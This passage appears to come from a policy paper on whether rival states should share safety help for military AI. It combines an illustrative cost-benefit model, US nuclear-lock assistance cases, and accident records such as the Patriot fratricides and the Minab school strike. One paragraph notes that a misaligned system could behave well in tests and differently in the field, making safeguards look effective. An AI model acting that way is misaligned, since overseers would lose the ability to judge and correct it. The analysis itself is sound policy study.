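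Safety information can also accelerate a race by revealing the sender's progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the economist Haotian Ding models a laboratory that can publish proof that it has found a dangerous capability. Outsiders can then fix the weakness, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower shared accident risk, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though the rival speeds up. But an outside subsidy that pays laboratories for warnings can lead them to issue ones that do more harm than good.

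If a state gains nothing from offering help except protection from a shared accident, its offer suggests that it expects this benefit to outweigh the downsides of helping. The offer is weaker evidence of this when it also brings the state prestige or intelligence about the recipient.

Most race models leave out the transfer of help from one rival to another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, takes the rate of safety learning as given and assumes it is the same for both players, so neither player can teach the other or refuse to be taught.

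### A simple test for an offer

The following comparison is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It includes the recipient's right to refuse. The helper gains from an offer if

*p·r·s − b − d > 0*

and the recipient gains from accepting it if

*p·r·h + b′ − e > 0*.

Here *p* is the chance each year that the recipient's controls fail, and *r* is the share of that risk that the help removes. A failure costs the helper *s* (the spillover) and the recipient *h*. The readiness effect is a cost *b* to the helper and a benefit *b′* to the recipient. Disclosing its methods costs the helper *d*, and exposure, for instance to a hidden off-switch, could cost the recipient *e*. All the costs and benefits are yearly and in the same arbitrary unit.

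Suppose that *p*, the yearly probability of a failure, is 0.02, and that a failure does 100 units of harm to the helper and 200 to the recipient. The helper could offer a finished device, such as a sealed lock for armed drones, or it could explain only the concept and let the recipient build its own.

| | Finished device | Concept alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Readiness effect (*b* and *b′*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
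| Disclosure cost (*d*) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exposure (*e*) | 3 | 1 |
| Helper's net gain | 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = **+0.1** | 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = **+0.2** |
| Recipient's net gain | 2.0 + 0.6 − 3.0 = **−0.4** | 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.0 = **+0.5** |

The recipient refuses the device and accepts the concept, even though the device would prevent more failures. The helper can't fix this by paying the recipient to take the device, because the helper gains only 0.1 and the recipient would need at least 0.4. Reducing the exposure would work better, since the recipient would accept the device if *e* fell below 2.6. That might happen if the recipient's engineers could take the device apart and make their own copies.

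The answer depends on what each government believes. If the recipient thinks its controls are twice as good as the helper thinks they are, and puts *p* at 0.01, it values the concept at −0.1 and turns it down. The helper may then have to persuade the recipient that it has a problem before offering a solution. Evidence of the recipient's weaknesses would be persuasive, but sharing it would also reveal how closely the helper has been watching.

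The helper could also attach a condition, such as a promise not to raise alert levels, though making such a promise last is difficult. If the recipient keeps the promise, both readiness terms become zero. For the concept, the helper's gain then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the recipient's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so both still benefit.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a related bargain, in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash works less well, because a laggard that receives a lump sum can keep the money and race anyway, while a leader that promises regular payments can stop once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring,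 but when the reward for winning is high, they work only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

### When more weapons cancel the benefit

Risk compensation can also be put into the comparison. Suppose that the recipient has *N* weapons and that each has the same small chance *f* of failing in a year. The expected number of failures is *N·f*. Help reduces it to *N·f*(1 − *r*), but if the recipient then enlarges its force to *M* weapons, the number becomes *M·f*(1 − *r*). The benefit disappears when

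*M*/*N* = 1/(1 − *r*).

If the help halves each weapon's risk of failure, a force twice as large has as many failures as before. If it removes 30% of the risk, the recipient needs only 43% more weapons to cancel the benefit. If it removes 90%, the force would have to grow tenfold. More hours on alert or more missions per weapon have the same effect as more weapons.

The helper's gain disappears well before that point, because it also has to cover *b* and *d*. With the numbers in the table, and with *b* and *d* held fixed, the helper loses by sharing the device once the recipient's force grows by more than 10%, and by sharing the concept once it grows by more than about 14%. The recipient may still be satisfied, since it would enlarge its force only if it valued the extra weapons more than the safety it gave up.

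Arsenals of AI weapons are easier to expand quickly than nuclear arsenals. A state that wants more nuclear weapons needs more fissile material, but it can copy an AI planner onto every suitable drone it already owns. A single software update could therefore double the number of AI weapons in service within days, before the helping state can see whether the new safeguards work.

### How the four dangers change the terms

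Accidents mainly raise *h*, the recipient's own loss. If the recipient would lose 200 from a failure but the helper only 20, explaining the concept still gives the recipient +0.5, while the helper's result falls to about −0.3. The helper again has a reason to help if its own forces might mistake the accident for an attack, which would raise *s*. Accident records can give at least a rough estimate of *p* for weapons that have been in service for years, but not for new ones.

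Theft mainly raises *s*, because thieves may use a stolen weapon or copied model weights against the helper. It also makes *p* harder to interpret, because thieves look for the weakest target. Better guards in one place may send them elsewhere, and a formula with a fixed yearly chance of failure doesn't account for this. Exposure is also high if the helper needs to see the recipient's guards and networks before giving advice. General standards that the recipient can apply by itself avoid much of this exposure.

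Use control changes the readiness terms most, because locks that a government trusts raise both *b* and *b′*. Doubts about a rival's lock can also make *e* large. The race models are least informative about use control because they treat each state as a single player. In these models, a disobedient colonel would have the same payoff as his government, so the government would have no reason to lock his weapons.

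With loss of control through misalignment, *r* is the hardest term to estimate, because a system that behaves well in a test and differently in the field could make a useless safeguard look effective. If *r* for the concept is actually 0 instead of 0.3, the helper ends up at −0.4 and the recipient at −0.7. The recipient may also deploy more systems because it believes they are under control, which would raise *p*.

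## Nuclear assistance: what rivals asked for, received and refused

The United States has already had to decide whether to help other countries control their nuclear weapons. In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding compares four such cases: the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 and Russia from 1994 to 2007. He draws on archives and 20 interviews.

Ding argues that rivals can share a simple method by explaining the idea, but can share a complex device only if their engineers already trust each other, because working on it together may expose secrets.

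A country can accept external protection, meaning fences, guards and sensors around a weapon, without telling the supplier much about the weapon. Integrated devices pose a greater risk to secrets because they are built into the weapon. For example, an engineer needs to know how a weapon fires to fit it with a permissive action link (PAL), a type of coded lock.

### Unauthorized use: the Soviet Union and China

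American help of this kind began under President Kennedy, who was motivated, according to Frketic and colleagues, by fear of nuclear disasters and "war by accident". An unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the potential spillover was about as large as it could be. Soviet leaders had their own reason to want locks, since a permissive action link (PAL) gives the government more power over the officers who hold its weapons.

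The United States gave the Soviet Union only the concept of the PAL. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks, so their government did not have to trust American hardware and the United States could keep its circuit designs secret.

*The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that Danny Stillman, an intelligence analyst at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made nine trips to Chinese nuclear sites between 1990 and 1999. On every trip, his hosts asked him to press Washington for PALs. They said that splits in their army during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had shown them the danger of unauthorized use of a weapon. They wanted older PALs, which would make Chinese bombs safer without compromising the security of American ones.

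Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official in the Clinton administration, told Coll that the request caused a big debate in Washington. He thought the Chinese were sincere, but the United States turned them down.

Tiananmen cannot fully explain China's interest in permissive action links (PALs), because China had asked for help with them years earlier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a 1982 visit to China's test site by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Agnew brought home a request for help with PALs, and the Department of Energy refused it, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The events of 1989 probably made China's existing wish for PALs more urgent.

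American officials who favoured working with China in the 1990s were mainly worried that its nuclear material might be poorly protected. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, had seen the Soviet collapse leave nuclear material poorly protected and wanted to know whether China had the same problem. He proposed a programme that included weapon safety and security, which had particularly interested his Chinese hosts. The State Department limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards (methods for tracking nuclear material and detecting its diversion).

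The main result was a week-long demonstration of ways to protect and account for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. This was quite different from what China's weapons scientists had asked for. Hu Side, a former head of their laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on such matters.

It is unclear whether China got its locks elsewhere. Coll reports that by the mid-1990s it had turned to Russia for PAL technology. Hecker and his colleagues wrote in 1994 only that China might have received such help. Hecker's later review of Russian publications found that the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together mainly on science and did little on safety or security. If Russia did supply the locks, the United States lost influence by refusing and still did not keep the technology from China.

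### Theft and insiders: Pakistan and Russia

In Pakistan's case, the American government mainly feared thieves and extremists. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) quotes an official who recalled fears that the Taliban would go looking for Pakistan's weapons once American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote that the Americans were also afraid an extremist government would replace his.

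According to Sanger and Broad, Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network convinced the Pakistanis that they needed tighter nuclear security. Khan, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He ran one of the country's nuclear laboratories, so physical barriers would have done little to stop him.

Over six years, the United States spent almost $100 million on Pakistan's nuclear security, about 1% of its known aid to the country in that period. It paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors and equipment to track nuclear material that left secure areas. It also trained Pakistani staff and began building a training centre, which was far behind schedule in 2007. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the effort as an attempt to repeat the success of the Nunn-Lugar programme,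 through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons.

Pakistan often refused to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, because that could reveal the location of its weapons or how much bomb fuel it was making. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". The United States could not tell how much risk it had removed, even when it helped with external protection.

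Washington considered offering Pakistan PALs at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its weapons. In 2001 many government nuclear experts favoured sharing the locks, but lawyers concluded that supplying even protective equipment for the weapons programme would break American and international law. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the PALs.

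The Pakistanis suspected that any American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden off-switch. Letting Pakistani engineers take a lock apart might have reassured them, but it would also have given them the knowledge that American officials wanted to protect. Such fears are very hard to remove because the helper has to disclose more to reduce the recipient's risk.

Russia and the United States got around this problem. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia's weapons laboratories were short of money, and both governments had reason to fear that someone would steal warheads or material. American and Russian laboratories began working together directly in 1992. Between 1994 and 2007, the period Ding studies, they jointly built technology for monitoring warheads. Both countries also declassified some warhead information to speed up the work, according to Sanger and Broad.

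Joint construction eases the fear of a hidden off-switch, because the recipient's engineers know what they have put into the device. The United States and Russia also had less to hide from each other than the United States and China did. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker describes the Russian collaboration as one between peers, whereas China would have had more to learn.

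### Accidents: China's warheads and French help

Accident prevention played a smaller part in these cases, although China seems to have needed it. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a nuclear explosion if the high explosive goes off at a single point. They also appeared to lack insensitive high explosives, which are less likely to go off in a fire or on impact.

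China worked on warhead safety itself. Its scientists told Hecker's delegation in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. That same week, without telling the visitors, they tested principles for a new generation of warheads that later made multiple-warhead missiles possible. A test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive high explosives, according to Chinese accounts that Hecker cites. The same series of tests thus produced both safety and military improvements, and a foreign adviser would have struggled to help with only one.

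The United States helped France, an ally, with its warheads from the early 1970s through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their approach and Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The scholar Richard Ullman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, explained that the exchanges mostly avoided actual weapon designs so as not to break American law.

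### Help that stopped outside the weapon

The table compares Ding's four cases.

| Case | Helper's main worry | Recipient's main worry | What the helper shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Unauthorized or accidental launch | Probably control over its own officers | The concept of the PAL |
| China, 1990–99 | Theft and spread of nuclear material | Unauthorized use | Basic methods of protecting and accounting for material |
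| Pakistan, from 1998 | Theft and extremist takeover | Insiders and unauthorized use | Fences, sensors, detectors and training |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Theft during political turmoil | Theft, with laboratories short of money | Jointly built warhead monitoring |

According to Ding, China and Pakistan both sought help against unauthorized use of their nuclear weapons but received mostly external protection. External protection such as a fence can keep out thieves, but it won't stop an officer already inside who decides to fire. The help therefore did more to address the helper's fear of theft than the recipients' fear that their own officers would disobey.

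The recipients could still benefit from this help. Better accounting for nuclear material makes it harder for an employee to steal it unnoticed, and Pakistan's military had its own reasons to keep militants away from its weapons. But the solution American officials offered China's weapons scientists did not address the specific problem the scientists had in mind.

For military AI, external protection would include vetting staff and guarding the computers that hold the model weights. An integrated device would be a lock inside the drone or its software, as in calls for a "PAL for AI". If the nuclear pattern holds, rivals will find it much easier to share advice on vetting than to share such a lock.

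### Other explanations for the refusals

Officials most often cited the law as their reason for refusing help. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak reason for refusing to help China. Its ban on helping others make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and the treaty already counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a weapon in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The treaty is a much stronger reason for refusing to help Pakistan, which first tested in 1998. American secrecy law was a separate obstacle in both cases.

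Ding's cases suggest that governments can overcome legal obstacles. The United States and Russia declassified information when they wanted to work together, and American scientists found a way to advise the French. Frketic and colleagues likewise argue that the United States had overcome the legal and secrecy objections before. Lawyers can still delay an offer, but their objections do not fully explain why the government looked for a way around the rules in some cases and accepted them in others.

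Ding's theory seems to explain these cases better than governments' preference for helping their friends. The Soviet Union learned of the PAL in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, while Pakistan, formally a major non-NATO ally, did not get the locks. According to Ding's theory, this happened because the Soviet Union needed only an idea, which required little trust between engineers.

China's request for older PALs is harder for this theory to explain, because an old lock should reveal less. One answer is that even an old lock has to be fitted into a particular warhead. Sanger and Broad note that the delicate part is burying the lock deep enough in the weapon that a thief cannot disable it. To advise on that, American engineers would have had to learn about Chinese warheads and probably reveal something about their own.

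Another explanation is the recipient's nuclear posture, meaning how it stores and deploys its weapons. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, under a few trusted guards, has less need for PALs. But a lack of demand cannot explain the Chinese case, because China kept asking. The evidence on Pakistan is less clear. Ding treats it as a country that wanted help preventing unauthorized use, whereas Sanger and Broad describe a debate in Washington over whether to offer PALs, and report that Pakistan was suspicious of American devices. Pakistan may have wanted the protection PALs provide, but not from American devices.

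The remaining explanation is the readiness effect, which made American policymakers wary of giving PALs to Pakistan. The same argument applied to the Soviet Union, whose weapons threatened the United States directly, yet Kennedy's government shared the concept of PALs with it. Fear of higher readiness may have mattered more in Pakistan's case because the United States had not yet fully accepted its arsenal in 1998. Ding's theory and the readiness effect both predict that the United States would refuse Pakistan, so the refusal is not evidence for one over the other.

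Hecker's account suggests that Ding's theory should give officials a larger role. American and Chinese scientists already had considerable contact before the refusals of the 1990s. Ray Nix of Los Alamos and Yang Fujia, who arranged many of the exchanges, had known each other since working in Copenhagen in 1964. Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990.

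From 1994, a committee drawn from six parts of the American government supervised the exchanges and kept them to approved subjects. Hecker says the laboratories lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists as a result. He championed the programme, so he may underrate the officials' concerns about espionage. Engineers may need to trust each other to share complex devices, and they can't build that trust without permission to meet. If Hecker is right, decisions in Washington partly caused the lack of trust between them.

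Those meetings also risked exposing each side's secrets. Stillman collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese nuclear scientists and passed what he learned to American intelligence after each trip. Three of the five Americans who toured the test site in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. China let them in anyway, perhaps because it wanted to show what it had achieved and learn how American laboratories worked. Some Americans thought their own side was giving away too much. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that such exchanges always reveal something about one's own side.

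### The limits of four American cases

The United States was the helper in all four of Ding's cases. Its secrecy laws and powerful laboratories shaped every decision, and another country might have decided differently. Russia's dealings with China would make a useful comparison, but very little about them is public.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Russia's engineers came to know and trust their American colleagues, but Russia also had nearly as much nuclear experience as the United States, an urgent problem and a need for American money. None of the other three cases had all of these conditions. A case with trust between engineers but little urgency, or the reverse, would test Ding's theory better.

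It is also hard to know whether the help worked. No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident or without authorization in any country, including those the United States refused to help, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a PAL or a fence prevented one. Pakistan refused to show how it used American equipment, which made even a simple inspection difficult.

Much of the evidence about what recipients wanted comes from Americans. The Chinese scientists who told Stillman about splits in the army may have given their real reason for asking for help, or the one they thought most likely to persuade Washington. Secrecy makes this harder to check. In 2001, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy were refusing to let Stillman publish a 500-page memoir of his visits.

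The cases also provide no direct evidence about loss of control through misalignment. American and Russian engineers could inspect a monitoring device together and agree on what it did, but two governments do not yet have a comparable way to inspect a trained AI model and determine what it will do.

### From the Cox report to July 2026

The American programme with China's weapons laboratories ended in 1999, when China broke off contact after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused it of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the evidence on behalf of American intelligence, found that China had obtained secret information by espionage. The panel thought China had more likely used this to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it advised against abandoning scientific contacts.

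A few years later both sides tried to resume work. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get agreement in Washington that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. China never received the letter, and the direct programme did not resume.

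Hecker explains that the accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because much of the public believed they had succeeded by stealing. Besides a hidden off-switch, a recipient may fear that its rival will later describe the help as charity or theft, especially if the recipient is proud of having built its weapons itself.

Civilian cooperation went further. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve physical protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two governments also supported a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes such work eventually improved security at China's military sites too, through contacts between Chinese institutes, but he says the Americans do not know how much of this work the military adopted.

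Experts outside government found another way to cooperate. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford University held with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2020. The participants worked out how terrorists might smuggle or disperse radioactive material and what a defence would need to do. The workshops largely avoided transferring sensitive technology, since China could build whatever equipment it decided it needed.

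Such discussions can also convince a recipient that it faces a danger. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues regarded it as a mainly foreign problem. It took several visits, and examples from the September 2001 attacks and an old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, to persuade them to do more before the Olympics. In the case of PALs, the Chinese already saw the danger and made the request themselves.

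According to Hecker, the two countries had practically no military or technical cooperation on nuclear matters by July 2026. He saw little political support in the United States for reviving it. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker compares it to the Cox report.

NTI (2026) says strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security, but unofficial contact continues. On July 28 and 29, 2026, American and Chinese experts met for a dialogue on the subject at the training centre near Beijing. NTI organized it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Chinese state centre that runs the site.

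The experts discussed the security of new types of reactor, norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, and the use of AI to manage data and detect intruders at nuclear sites. These uses of AI again help with external protection rather than with the control of AI weapons.

RAND draws a similar lesson for talks with China on AI. It sees the PAL case as evidence that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it suggests that it may be safer to leave technical matters aside and discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting, to avoid helping China improve its AI.

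## Accidents: the record of fielded systems

Incident reports are a natural subject for such talks, because armed forces have for decades used weapons that classify targets automatically, and some have killed the wrong people. Some of the most thorough public inquiries concern the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot in 2003

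Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes several faults that had to coincide. The battery's computer recognized hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Its criteria were set broadly to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they also fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder was not answering, probably because of a power failure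 that the cockpit instruments did not show. Nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to check a second, simpler signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The crew could have overruled the computer. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how the system and its operators worked together, puts the time at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

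Eleven days later, a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the aircraft as a missile. This agreement made all the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. But the batteries shared a design and a style of training, so their agreement was probably weak evidence that the target was a missile, much like agreement between two vision models trained on the same pictures.

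Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% hit the wrong target. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counts about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days, or about one shoot-down per 20,000 flights. Such rare errors could still make up 18% of engagements because there were so few real missiles. A system that misjudged one friendly flight in 10,000 would produce about four false targets in 41,000 flights, alongside nine real ones. An AI weapon on patrol in peacetime would face an even higher ratio of false targets to real ones, since almost everything it detects is harmless.

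Hawley found that tests before the war had revealed errors in how the Patriot classified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct them and the Army did not teach crews about them. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. But in a later test of upgraded software, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent".

### Failures since 2024

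On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake, shooting down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s while defending an aircraft carrier's escort group against an attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The jet's crew ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile, and that a Navy inquiry found a series of problems behind the decision to fire.

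Software failure is harder to separate from human error in the US Navy's tests of drone boats. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes the command to a human participant. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, a source described a mixture of human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and outside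 autonomy software.

A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials worked on a software fault, a second drone boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software.

The deadliest case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign. A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had committed a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission reported 157 deaths. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that more than 120 children were killed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

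Outdated data seems to have been the main cause of the US strike on an Iranian primary school. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays American accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry. Years earlier, analysts had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated entries. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

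Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, Pentagon investigators were citing both excessive reliance on AI and the old images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

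Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, explains that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the attackers had aimed at the military base next to the school and missed, so a more accurate missile would not have saved the school. With an up-to-date database, the same software and officers would probably not have targeted the building. If nobody meant to hit a school, the strike counts as an accident in the surety sense, though it may still be a crime.

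Much less is on the public record about loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and then crash into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Russia has made wide use of one in Ukraine, the Lancet, which reportedly has AI-based targeting. There seems to be no public inquiry into its mistakes comparable to the British one on the Tornado.

### Who bore the harm

| Case | Main causes | Who bore the harm |
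|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Broad software criteria, transponder fault, crew trained to trust the system | An ally: two British aircrew died |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | Two batteries and a command centre made the same error | Own forces: the pilot died |
| F/A-18, December 2024 | A ship mistook the jet for a cruise missile | Own forces: a jet lost |
| Drone boat, June 2025 | Accidental command; human or software origin disputed | The test team: a boat captain thrown into the water |
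| Drone boats, July 2025 | Software failure and human error | Own programme: a collision between test boats |
| Minab school, February 2026 | Stale data, too much trust in software | Civilians in an enemy country: 157 deaths |

In five of the six cases, the harm fell on the owner, its partners or an ally. Counting deaths instead of accidents reverses the result, since three people died in those five cases and 157 died in the sixth, at Minab. The list probably also overstates the owner's share of accidents, because armed forces have to explain a dead pilot to a family or an ally, and so are more likely to investigate that death publicly than the deaths of foreign civilians.

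After most of these accidents, the system's owner has a strong reason to prevent another, but a rival has little reason to help. A Chinese official loses nothing when an American ship shoots down an American jet, and may even welcome it.

Owners can still neglect accidents that hurt them. The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. The Army already had test results showing the Patriot's problem, so a foreign test method would have added little.

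Iran's government had the most to gain from better American data at Minab. It would not help the United States improve the missiles falling on its territory, but a government in that position can publish the coordinates of its schools and hospitals. Doing so reveals little that is secret, although the attacker may suspect that some of the schools are really bases.

The main exception is an accident that crosses a border or happens in a crisis. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Hawley criticizes the Patriot programme for never mentioning the case in its studies of human performance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back or recommends doing so. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, writes that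 the neighbouring state may retaliate without knowing the cause, and that another failure becomes more likely if either side responds with more AI weapons. Such an accident could do enormous harm beyond the state that fielded the system, so a rival has good reason to help prevent it even if it cares nothing for that state's soldiers.

Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any category of AI-powered military crisis, and Xiao (2025), in a reply with the same title, repeats the finding. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant, attributes this to a lack of data on real military AI failures. Sisson suggests that governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. But governments will not foresee every scenario, and Sun warns that an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

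A helper can at least calculate how likely a crisis must be for help to be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the helper lost 0.4 units a year by sharing a concept that removed 30% of the risk. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if *p*, the yearly chance of a failure, is above 0.4/(0.3*s*), where *s* is the spillover, or the helper's loss from a failure. For an accident with a spillover of 20 units, *p* must be above 6.7%. For a crisis with a spillover of 1,000, a yearly risk of 0.13% is enough, or about one crisis in 750 years. No existing method can distinguish a risk of 0.13% from one a tenth as large, so two reasonable officials could disagree about an offer and neither could prove the other wrong.

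### What safety help would consist of

Test methods are probably the easiest help to share. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to Sisson's paper, suggests that the United States and China exchange their principles for testing military AI and descriptions of how they test it, but no code. The Patriot record provides several such principles. Hawley argues that testers should judge the operators and the software as one system, and should train the operators properly before the test begins. The Army had assumed, without checking, that crews would make up for the computer's known errors. The Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing situations that nobody had described to the crew in advance.

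This advice discloses almost nothing, and a Chinese officer can already read Hawley's report. Detailed results are much more sensitive. A set of images that fooled a vision model would show an enemy how to fool it again.

Incident reports fall somewhere in between. The British summary on the Tornado is useful to any air force whose transponders might fail without warning the pilot. It also reveals how a Patriot recognizes missiles and roughly how long its crew has to decide. British and American investigators shared information openly, including witness statements, but they were allies. The Pentagon kept the Defense Science Board's full report secret and released only a summary, even to the American public. Rivals could tell each other the type of failure and the remedy but leave out the sensor data. Kahl proposes a shared taxonomy of failures and incidents, which would let each side report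 in the same terms.

Civilian investigators offer a model for such reports. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and courts normally cannot use its reports to decide who is liable. The MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) concerns a survey drone that sank after a boat carrying wind farm workers hit it. The report gives the time, place and damage, and lists the subjects under investigation, including whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other.

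Investigations like these can also lead to design rules. In August 2024 a pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran over a US government drone boat that was collecting water samples. American investigators found the drone hard to detect and poorly monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*) and issued six recommendations (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*). A navy could follow similar rules in peacetime, but in a war it will want its drones to be hard to see.

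After the Tornado's loss, a senior British commander recommended that every aircraft complete a friend-or-foe check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. Similar rules for the recent cases might require a switch that disconnects a drone boat's engine during towing, and an expiry date on targets after which planners must obtain new images. Neither rule would require the helper to see inside the recipient's weapons. But Kahl warns that if each side wants proof that the other follows a rule, the necessary transparency could expose weaknesses and invite espionage.

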